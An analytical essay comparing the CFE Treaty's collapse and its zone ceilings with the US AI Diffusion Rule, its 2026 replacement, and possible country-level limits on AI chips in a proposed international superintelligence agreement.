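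NATO announced on the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. The treaty still had no provision for suspension, but NATO's legal case was stronger than Russia's had been in 2007, because Russia, whose forces the limits were mainly meant to contain, had left the treaty and was fighting a large war inside the treaty area. Since NATO's members suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing, they could also resume it without ratifying it again.

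The Arms Control Association gives two military reasons for the decision. NATO gained more freedom to deploy forces on its northern and southern flanks, including in Romania and Bulgaria. Its members also no longer had to share information about their forces with countries close to Russia.

The table shows what each step ended and what continued.

| Date | Step | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
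| 12 December 2007 | Russia suspends | Russia's detailed data and notices, inspections in Russia, its acceptance of the limits | Russia's seat in the Joint Consultative Group; full compliance by NATO |
| 22 November 2011 | The United States limits its cooperation, and others follow | Data for Russia and inspections by Russia | The numerical limits; all obligations towards other parties |
| March 2015 | Russia leaves the Joint Consultative Group | Russia's part in discussions of compliance | Russia's legal status as a party |
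| 2023 | Poland limits its cooperation with Belarus | Mainly notices, data and inspections | Poland's ceilings |
| 7 November 2023 | Russia's withdrawal takes effect | All of Russia's rights and duties | The treaty among the other 29 parties |
| From 7 December 2023 | NATO's members suspend | Their limits, data and inspections | Their legal status as parties |

### Who still applies the treaty

Russia's withdrawal did not automatically end the CFE Treaty for the 29 remaining parties, 22 of which belong to NATO. The United States suspended its obligations from 7 December 2023, but each ally had to act under its own law, and Turkey's suspension began only in April 2024. Belarus, which already had little cooperation with Poland, also suspended the treaty in 2024.

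That leaves at most six states that could still be applying the treaty: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Ukraine. It is unclear whether any of them still exchange data under it or inspect one another. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan kept implementing the inspection protocol after Russia suspended its participation in 2007, but most of the states they could inspect or receive inspectors from have since stopped taking part.

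Even full compliance by all six states would preserve little of the original design. All six belong to the Eastern group, so the treaty no longer balances two groups. None has territory in the central zone, and the only location limits that could still matter are those on the southern flank. Russia, the main target of those limits, is outside the treaty, and its army occupies part of Ukraine's share of the zone.

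### Why Russia left

Russia gave several reasons over the years, and they do not fit the timing equally well.

Russia was right that the treaty's map of Europe was outdated. American Diplomacy's *CFE will it remain a cornerstone of European security* (2007) described a dividing line that had moved east, with new NATO members bordering a Russia that felt "surrounded and cheated". By 2008, states had destroyed or converted 17,955 more weapons than required, which suggests that many of the ceilings no longer constrained anyone. But the 1999 agreement corrected much of this, and in 2010 the United States offered to negotiate further changes. Russia would probably have tried harder to use that offer if its main concern had been modernising the treaty.

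In April 2007, Putin made NATO members' ratification of the adapted treaty his condition for continuing to implement the CFE Treaty, and their long delay gave him a real grievance. But Russia's demands in June went well beyond ratification, and it suspended implementation while NATO was offering to move towards ratification in parallel with Russian troop withdrawals.

Russia has complained about NATO's enlargement more consistently than about anything else, in 2007, 2021, 2023 and 2026. The timing weakens enlargement as a full explanation for the suspension and withdrawal, because Russia accepted limits after two rounds of it. Russia signed the adapted treaty in 1999, eight months after three countries joined NATO, and ratified it in 2004, three months after seven more joined, including the Baltic states. Finland's accession in April 2023 may explain why the formal withdrawal came that spring,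 but by then Russia had not applied the treaty for more than 15 years.

When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007, the grounds that the Kremlin published with the decree concerned NATO's enlargement, ratification, the Baltic states and American bases in Romania and Bulgaria. JURIST's *Russia suspends participation in Europe arms treaty* (2007) instead took the Kremlin's "extraordinary circumstances" to mean the American missile defence plan for Poland and the Czech Republic. Putin had linked that plan to the treaty in a speech in April, but missile interceptors were not among the treaty's five categories of equipment. The United States cancelled the Polish and Czech sites in September 2009, though it replaced them with a different plan, and Russia did not resume compliance. The missile dispute probably helps to explain the tone and timing of Putin's speech more than the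 suspension itself.

The flank limits had a direct military effect, although Russia had exceeded them for years. In August 2008, less than eight months after suspending the treaty, Russia sent forces from the North Caucasus into Georgia. Because of the suspension, it no longer had to report equipment moving into the North Caucasus or let inspectors look for it.

This sequence doesn't prove that Russia suspended the treaty to prepare for the war. Russia had already fought twice in Chechnya with far more equipment than the flank limits allowed, while remaining a party to the treaty. The suspension removed a legal and diplomatic nuisance, but the treaty had never physically stopped the Russian army.

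The flank explanation is weaker for Ukraine. Of the Russian regions next to Ukraine, only Rostov had been in the old flank zone. Bryansk, Kursk, Belgorod and Voronezh were in the Moscow military district, which belonged to the large zone. The limits agreed at Tashkent allowed Russia more than 4,000 tanks in active units in its territory outside the flank. Even if Russia had still been observing the treaty, much of the build-up before the 2022 invasion might therefore not have broken any zone limit.

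A working adapted treaty would also not necessarily have made the concentration of Russian forces in Belarus unlawful. With Belarus's consent, Russia could have stationed tanks there as long as the two countries' combined total on Belarusian territory did not exceed 1,800, with up to 459 more allowed in exceptional circumstances. The treaty would, however, have given Ukraine and its neighbours data, notifications and a right to inspect. Crimea was different, because Russia increased its forces there after 2014 without Ukraine's consent.

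A commentary that the Carnegie Endowment republished in May 2007 described the moratorium as part of a wider break with the West, which began with the Munich speech and included attacks on foreign influence inside Russia. This fits Wilcox's conclusion that Moscow wanted to dominate its neighbours. The talks of 2010 and 2011 are the best evidence for this view, because Russia could have renegotiated the old limits but would not accept a requirement for host-country consent to foreign forces.

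Inspections may also have played a part. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia found them overly intrusive and tried to frustrate them. That could help explain why Russia stopped both allowing inspections and observing the limits, although its total holdings were well below its ceilings.

The most convincing account gives different reasons for Russia's suspension and its failure to return. In 2007 Russia wanted to escape the flank limits and gain leverage over NATO, and it left itself a way back. After 2008 it also had troops in Georgia, and after 2014 in Crimea, that it could not reconcile with the requirement for host consent. By 2023 withdrawal was largely a formality, since Russia was at war with Ukraine, another party to the treaty.

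### Talks about talks in late 2026

European security arrangements returned to the diplomatic agenda in autumn 2026, when Russia, Ukraine and the United States held talks in Abu Dhabi on ending the war. European diplomats told the Financial Times that their governments were ready to discuss reviving some conflict-prevention mechanisms, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). They mentioned the Open Skies Treaty, which Russia left in 2021, and limits on deploying certain missiles. Meduza's report does not mention new ceilings on tanks or artillery.

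Two days later, on 12 November, 40 European states set out a more cautious position in Dublin. Their declaration, published as Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026), called for credible security guarantees for Ukraine and named the defence of their security interests as a common objective. According to Primorske novice's *Evropske države postavile pogoje za pogovore o varnosti z Rusijo* (2026), they supported talks on managing and reducing military risks, but only once peace had been restored. The declaration also treats existing agreements, including NATO's founding treaty, as the continuing basis of peace in Europe. European governments were thus willing in principle to discuss military limits, but not as a condition of a ceasefire.

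In a paper dated 10 November, Russia asked NATO to withdraw troops and dismantle bases in all the countries that joined after 1997, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia demands that NATO return to its 1997 borders* (2026). The New York Times had seen the paper, and two sources had authenticated it. Russian negotiators presented it as an opening position and said Putin could be flexible. The Kremlin denied a separate German report that it wanted Finland to leave NATO. It publicly supported an American proposal to review European security more broadly, according to an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *Russia Revives Prewar Demands as US Pushes European Security in Ukraine Talks* (2026).

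The demand about 1997 would limit forces by location, barring foreign NATO forces from 16 of the alliance's 32 members. It closely resembles the ban on foreign forces that Russia proposed in the adaptation talks. The CFE Treaty set the same zone ceilings for both sides, but nothing reported from the new paper would limit Russian forces in Kaliningrad, Belarus or the regions next to the Baltic states.

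In early December, Russia's chief arms control delegate in Vienna, Yulia Zhdanova, said that no substantive discussion of conventional arms control was possible until the root causes of the crisis had been removed, and that militarisation was incompatible with such control (Popov, 2026, *В РФ заявили о невозможности диалога о контроле над вооружениями с Западом*). Europe is rearming in response to the war in Ukraine, which Moscow blames on NATO's expansion, so each side was asking the other to change course before talks could begin.

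Zhdanova doubted that the OSCE should have a role in any future system, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), although she said on the same day that Russia would discuss security with individual European countries. Russia and Finland, for instance, could agree bilaterally to keep heavy weapons away from their border. But that agreement would not stop Russia from moving the same tanks towards Estonia, which is the problem the flank states raised in 1990.

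## A US rule that capped AI chips by country

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips companies could send to most of the world's countries. Like the CFE Treaty, the rule set numerical limits for particular places, but the United States imposed it without the agreement of the countries it limited. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

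### What the rule counted

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of these chips connected in data centres. Analysts commonly measure the capacity of other chips against Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two H100-equivalents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, measures a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, allotted most middle-tier countries 790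 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

The CFE Treaty counted old and new tanks equally, so a state could strengthen its army within its ceiling by replacing old tanks with better ones. Under the US rule, a better chip used up more of a country's allocation.

### Three tiers of countries

| Tier | Countries | Limit on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway and Taiwan | No national limit |
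| Middle | More than 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 H100-equivalents each for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, and also Macau | Exporters needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

In the middle tier, BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and refuse them after that. Buyers in the same country therefore competed for one allowance, much as the members of a CFE bloc had shared one ceiling.

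A government could double its country's allocation to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count against the national cap. The White House had universities, hospitals and research organisations in mind, and said most orders were this small. But 30 separate buyers could have imported about 51,000 chips this way, more than the undoubled national allocation of about 50,000.

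The standard allocation was the same for countries of very different sizes. It came to about one H100-equivalent per 14 people in Luxembourg and about one per 28,000 in India. It was also small by industry standards, since a single data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100s in late 2024.

The tiers divided existing alliances. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. Thirteen NATO members were in the top tier, and the other 19, including Poland, the Baltic states and Turkey, were in the middle one.

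### Shares for approved companies

Large data centre operators could avoid the national allocations by applying to BIS for approval. The rule offered two kinds of approval, which Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes as part of a system of "relative shares and absolute caps".

Companies from the top tier, such as the big American cloud providers, could obtain "universal" status if they met security standards. They then had to observe limits on how they spread their computing around the world:

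- A company based in the United States had to keep at least half of its AI computing there.
- No company could place more than a quarter outside the top tier, a limit also described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).
- No company could place more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

Under the rule, an American company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may place up to 250,000 outside the top tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, so it needs at least four such countries to use its full allowance. The limits overlap as the nested zones of 1990 did, so a chip in India counts towards both the 7 per cent and the 25 per cent.

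A company based in a middle-tier country could instead seek "national" status, which allowed it to buy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Like the national allocation, this limit was a fixed number.

Chips that approved companies installed did not count against a country's 50,000. If four companies the size of the one in the example each placed 70,000 chips in Malaysia, the country would have 280,000, more than five times its allocation. The allocation mainly limited what a country's own firms and government could buy without American approval of the buyer, so it was not a territorial ceiling in the CFE sense. It left much more room for data centres run by American companies, whereas the adapted CFE Treaty guaranteed room for a state's own tanks before its allies' tanks.

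### Fixed numbers and shares

The next table shows what happens to the limits if the company in the example doubles in size, and then doubles again.

| Company's total | Most outside the top tier (25 per cent) | Most in one middle-tier country (7 per cent) | National allocation for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 140,000 | 50,000 |
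| 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 280,000 | 50,000 |

A fixed cap gets tighter as an industry grows. If the world's AI computing doubled every year, an allocation equal to 1 per cent of the total at the start of 2025 would equal an eighth of 1 per cent three years later. The CFE Treaty's ceilings became looser because European armies were shrinking, so its parties could leave an outdated total in place for years without much trouble. A government that caps a growing technology has to keep revising the number or accept that it will become more restrictive every year. BIS had set the national allocation only up to the end of 2027.

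Shares need less revision because they preserve a proportion whatever the total. But this also means they put no upper limit on the computing power in any country, since a country's amount can quadruple if the total does. A share therefore suits a government that mainly wants to keep its lead, but gives little protection to one that worries about how much computing power another country has in absolute terms.

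The 7 per cent limit also gave companies a reason to build in the United States and allied countries. A company already at the limit in India could add 7,000 H100-equivalents there only if it added 93,000 elsewhere. A company could also exceed the limit by closing data centres elsewhere. If the company in the example closed American data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents, its total would fall to 900,000 and its limit in India to 63,000, so the 70,000 already there would be 7,000 too many.

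A share is also harder to verify than a fixed limit, because an inspector needs to know the company's worldwide total on the same date as well as what is in the country. The US government could require companies that wanted its approval to report their totals, but getting such reports from a foreign government would have been much harder.

A later US rule on chip sales to China also set its limit as a share. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell certain chips to China and Macau, but limited shipments of each product there to half the volume sold in the United States, so the limit rose with American sales.

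### The case for the rule and the objections

Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden administration wanted to make sales to allies easier and reduce China's access to advanced computing. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented the rule as protecting national security while advancing innovation. The rule also added controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because someone who steals them can run the model without having trained it.

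Officials were concerned about China rather than most of the middle-tier countries themselves. They feared that chips sold in those countries would end up in China, or that Chinese companies would use them remotely. Reviewing each sale works only if officials spot dishonest buyers, whereas a national cap limits how many chips can be diverted through a country even if licensing officers miss every smuggler.

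The AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, used this argument in April 2025 to urge the new administration not to delay the rule. It warned that a delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. It also wanted to lower the size limit for orders that needed no licence, since smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones.

Chip makers stood to lose sales. According to GZERO Media (2025), Nvidia said the rule would "only weaken America's global competitiveness", and the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to its publication days before a change of president. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argued that uncertainty and rapid changes in export policy hurt American firms that follow the rules and drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. It noted that China had created a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund the year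 before.

The strength of that last objection depended on whether China had chips to sell. Anthropic thought Chinese chips still faced large production and engineering problems, which would have left middle-tier buyers with few alternatives in 2025. But the rule also gave those buyers a reason to support a Chinese supplier once one was ready, and BIS could do little to change that by tightening the allocations further.

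Middle-tier governments objected to their placement as well as to the chip caps. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said that it was concerned about the restrictions on some EU members, and that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule fit poorly with the EU's single market because companies in Germany could buy chips freely while those in Poland could not.

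Analysts were mostly struck by how much the United States was trying to manage. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history", because it dictated how many chips a country could import, where companies could put them and how they had to secure them. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group worried about how officials would implement the rule when only a few allies had unrestricted access. BIS would also have had to decide who got the last licences under each national cap.

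### A limit without consent

The United States could impose these limits without any foreign government signing an agreement, because almost every advanced AI chip depends on American designs, software or manufacturing equipment. Its export controls apply to such chips even when a company makes them in Taiwan and sells them to a buyer in Brazil.

The CFE parties had accepted their limits. When Russia complained about the flank in 1993, other governments could answer that it had agreed to its quota at Tashkent the year before. India and Poland had never agreed to the limit of 50,000 chips. The rule bound exporters and the companies that handled the chips, so a middle-tier government broke no promise if its firms bought from China or if it made little effort to stop smuggling.

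These governments also got nothing comparable in return. The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for the two blocs and gave each state the right to inspect the others. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States set no ceiling for itself. A middle-tier country had no right to information about American data centres and no seat in a body that could revise its allocation. The arrangement for doubling the allocation came closest to a bargain because a government could refuse it, but that government would have been negotiating over a limit Washington had already imposed.

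Acting alone had the advantage of speed. The adapted CFE Treaty needed 30 ratifications, but BIS could put its rule into effect on publication. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the conditions on approved companies. Because the rule needed no ratification, a new administration could drop it just as easily.

### Withdrawal and what came next

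On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for the next 18 months, but nobody enforced it. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026, apparently to replace the existing rule with a "more streamlined framework", but withdrew it on 13 March. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the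 office did not review the planned rescission, because the department had not yet taken the formal steps.

This half-withdrawal also caused confusion about older controls. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved a 2023 licence requirement, covering companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, to a different section of the regulations. Exporters asked whether the requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the rule that moved it. BIS confirmed that it did, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June.

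An interim final rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) gives the new rule's title as "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements but no national allocations or company shares.

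The new rule singles out five countries instead of more than 100, requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would be diverted (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters don't need a licence for sales to companies with American headquarters if they report them. An American cloud provider can therefore build in Malaysia without the old limit of 7 per cent, while a Malaysian company has to wait for a licence.

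The other main change concerns who uses a chip. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import the chips could therefore use them in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the export restrictions this way. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work among them.

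Data centres that already provided that much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

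## Writing location limits into an AI agreement

The CFE Treaty limited tanks by zone because a tank is most dangerous near a border it might cross. Distance matters much less for AI chips. A company in Shanghai can remotely train a model on chips in Malaysia, so moving the chips closer to an opponent gives no military advantage. An international agreement that limited computing by country would need some other purpose.

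Limits on where AI chips are located could plausibly serve four purposes: giving inspectors access, reducing what a host government could seize, slowing down a state that decides to break the agreement, and keeping a balance between states. One way to test these purposes is against a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

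### Inspection and seizure

Inspectors have to be able to reach the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that every large cluster be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. The coalition's technical body could also order a state to move its chips into fewer facilities. These rules govern the number and location of sites. A ceiling on the number of chips in a country would add little, since a state that turns inspectors away is a problem whether it has 20,000 chips or 200,000.

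A country's size does matter for visits to suspected secret sites. The draft allows at most 20 of these challenge inspections a year in any party's territory, however large it is. The CFE Treaty based its inspection quotas on the number of units and sites a state declared, and that approach would suit China or the United States better than a flat number.

The risk of seizure is a stronger reason to limit chips by country. A government could welcome a foreign company's data centre, wait until it was full of chips and then nationalise it. A limit on the chips in each country would cap how many its government could seize. Scher and colleagues also mention that states could deliberately expose important AI infrastructure to seizure by putting it in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's state left the agreement.

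Both arguments depend on who can operate the chips. If the owner or the coalition could disable them remotely, a government that seized them would gain much less. The draft lists remote shutdown as a possible verification method, but according to its commentary, current chips have only limited security features.

### Time to break out

A state "breaks out" of an agreement when it abandons the limits and tries to build the banned system before others can stop it. The more chips it controls, the less time it needs. The table shows how long a training run would take if each H100-equivalent performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Two other proposals would ban training at the higher figure, 10²⁷ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement measures.

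| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

A ceiling on a state's chips would slow a training run, since halving the chips doubles the time needed, but it would have to be very low to make much difference. For a run of 10²⁷ operations to take at least a year, the state could have no more than about 32,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than many single data centres now contain. A limit on chips in the state's own territory would also miss those its companies owned abroad, which it could go on using after breaking the agreement until the host countries cut off access.

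Scher and colleagues deal with breakout mainly through monitoring and a possible limit on how many AI chips the world produces each year. They acknowledge that leaving existing chips in use keeps the breakout time short. Dismantling the chips and the factories could stretch it to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the permitted uses of AI.

### Balance between states

States might want limits by country because they care how much computing power their rivals have. Computing power is now very unevenly distributed. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. In a broad search of China's main data centre hubs, they found only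 two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Nvidia will also produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

Equal ceilings for China and the United States would therefore be hard to set. A ceiling of one million H100-equivalents each would be too low for the United States to keep even Colossus 2 at its present size. A ceiling high enough for all current American data centres would hardly restrict China for years to come. In 1990 the Soviet Union accepted the deeper cuts largely for the sake of its economy. The United States would need an equally strong motive to do the same, such as a conviction that the technology threatened its survival.

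Unequal ceilings that preserved the American lead would be easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. The two governments would also have to agree on what to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Huawei would therefore look much closer to Nvidia under a limit that counted memory than under one that counted operations.

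A balance between states would not by itself make AI safer, but governments might refuse to sign without one. Maintaining that balance is the purpose that most clearly requires a numerical limit for each country.

### What the proposals say about location

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, and listed no limit by country. Seven of the proposals include a register of chip locations. Two include caps on chip production, and only Scher and colleagues' draft would gather existing chips into monitored facilities. The survey left out proposals without detailed enforcement measures, so another proposal may include a limit by country.

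An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, took a similar approach. It proposed a worldwide cap on the computing used to develop any one AI system. States would report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty would not limit how much hardware they could have.

These proposals would track where chips are so that inspectors can check how people use them. Scher and colleagues would require a state to register its large clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The state would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. But sales between members would normally be approved, so a member could keep adding chips as long as they went into monitored facilities and total production stayed within any worldwide limit.

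### Owner, host and user

If an agreement set limits by country, it would have to specify which state is responsible for each chip. A tank in the CFE area usually belonged to the army that used it, but a chip may belong to a company from one country, be located in a second and be used by a customer in a third.

Scher and colleagues make the host country responsible. Each party must ensure that large clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities, while companies still own their chips and can keep using them for permitted work. This makes sense for inspections because only the host can open the building, but it does not limit how many chips a country's companies control worldwide.

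The adapted CFE Treaty counted a tank under both its owner's national ceiling and its host's territorial ceiling. Suppose an AI agreement did the same, treating a company's chips as belonging to the state where the company has its headquarters. The home state has a national ceiling of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. The host state has a national ceiling of 200,000 and a territorial ceiling of 300,000. A company from the home state builds a data centre with 120,000 H100-equivalents in the host state.

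| Event | Home state, national count (limit 1,000,000) | Host, national count (limit 200,000) | Host, territorial count (limit 300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre opens | 800,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| The foreign company installs 120,000 | 920,000 | 150,000 | 270,000 |
| The host's own companies then add 50,000 at home | 920,000 | 200,000 | 320,000, or 20,000 too many |
| Or the host seizes the data centre instead | 800,000 | 270,000, or 70,000 too many | 270,000 |

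The third row shows how a foreign data centre can use up room that the host's own companies need. The host could have avoided this by approving only 100,000 foreign H100-equivalents, the difference between its two ceilings. It would have to decide before construction, because a data centre is much harder to remove than a tank battalion.

In the last row, the host seizes the chips without moving them, which puts it over its national ceiling. If the agreement had only a territorial ceiling, the seizure would not break any limit. If it had only national ceilings, foreign companies could install any number of chips in the host country, and the host could seize them all. An agreement meant to guard against seizure therefore needs both kinds of ceiling.

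Neither ceiling restricts customers, so a developer in a fourth country could rent all 120,000 H100-equivalents without using any of its own government's allowance. Limits on training would have to cover this case. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly covers it by making each state responsible for activities in its jurisdiction, even if a project is spread across several countries. The US rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring licences based on where a data centre's customers are headquartered.

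### Fixed numbers, shares and zones

Fixed ceilings would tighten quickly, as the national allocations in the US rule of 2025 would have. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a ceiling set at 10 per cent of the total would be less than 0.3 per cent of it three years later. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity of newly sold chips has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Even at that rate, a fixed ceiling would tighten much faster than diplomats usually revise treaties.

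Shares avoid this problem but depend on a trusted figure for the world total. A state that suspected its rivals of hiding chips could argue that the total, and therefore its own allowance, should be higher.

Fixed numbers become more practical if the agreement also slows production. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's Executive Council limit annual output to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. The parties could then set ceilings in H100-equivalents for several years and raise them on a schedule that matches the production limit.

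The nested zones in the 1990 CFE Treaty let equipment move away from a central front. AI computing has no such front, so it would be simpler to treat each country as a separate zone, as the adapted treaty mostly did.

Nested limits might still be useful within a country. Chips at one site can train a large model more easily than the same number spread across many sites, so a state could have one limit for its territory and a lower one for any single site. Better methods of training across distant sites would make the site limit less effective, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such methods.

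### Temporary excess and trading

The main argument for temporary deployments under the CFE Treaty is that a country under threat may need its allies' tanks on its own soil. This argument does not apply to chips, because a country that suddenly needs more computing power can rent it abroad.

An operator replacing old chips may need to install the new ones before removing the old. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, retired chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a data centre at its ceiling could not install the new chips first. The agreement could make a small exception for old chips that inspectors have seen switched off and sealed, with a fixed date for destroying them.

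An exception for working chips would be much riskier, because even a brief excess could be long enough for a forbidden training run. The adapted CFE Treaty let an exercise exceed a territorial ceiling for up to 42 days. In that time, an extra 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 360 times what Scher and colleagues would allow in a single training run.

Trading would let states sell allowances they had little use for. A poorer country, for example, could earn money from a national ceiling it could not afford to fill. The world total would stay the same, but there is a danger that allowances would become concentrated in a few states. If the United States bought the allowances of 20 small countries, its breakout time would shrink even though nobody had exceeded a limit.

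The adapted CFE Treaty handled a similar problem by limiting how much a state could gain in five years without the others' approval. An AI agreement could do the same, and could permit trade in territorial allowances only between countries where inspectors already have full access. It should record allowances to own chips separately from allowances to host them, because buying one has different effects on breakout and seizure than buying the other.

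### What can be located

A limit by country is useful only if other states can tell roughly how many chips each country contains. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for this threshold comes from a single automated classifier, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

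Cooling equipment explains most of the difference:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents** fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but need large cooling towers or chillers that are unusual on a building that small.
- **1,000** can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100** fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The threshold also depends on chip efficiency. If Horinger's four main buildings have similar capacity, the site needs about 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1 kilowatt in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. A 10-megawatt site with Huawei's chips would then have only about 4,000 H100-equivalents. More efficient chips would let a state hide more computing power at a site with the same cooling equipment.

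Finding a site is easier than measuring what is in it. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images of Horinger, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. Their 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody could tell from this estimate whether Huawei was complying with a limit of 100,000 at the site. Inspectors would have to go inside or check the chips against a register.

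Ownership is easier to trace than location. A public survey by Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, placed 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in known facilities. It traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. The survey covered only large sites, so a fuller search would place more chips. Even so, the figures suggest that governments could begin checking national ceilings from sales and company records before they could check territorial ones.

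Some chips would probably escape both counts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A ceiling for China could therefore be wrong by several hundred thousand chips from the day it took effect.

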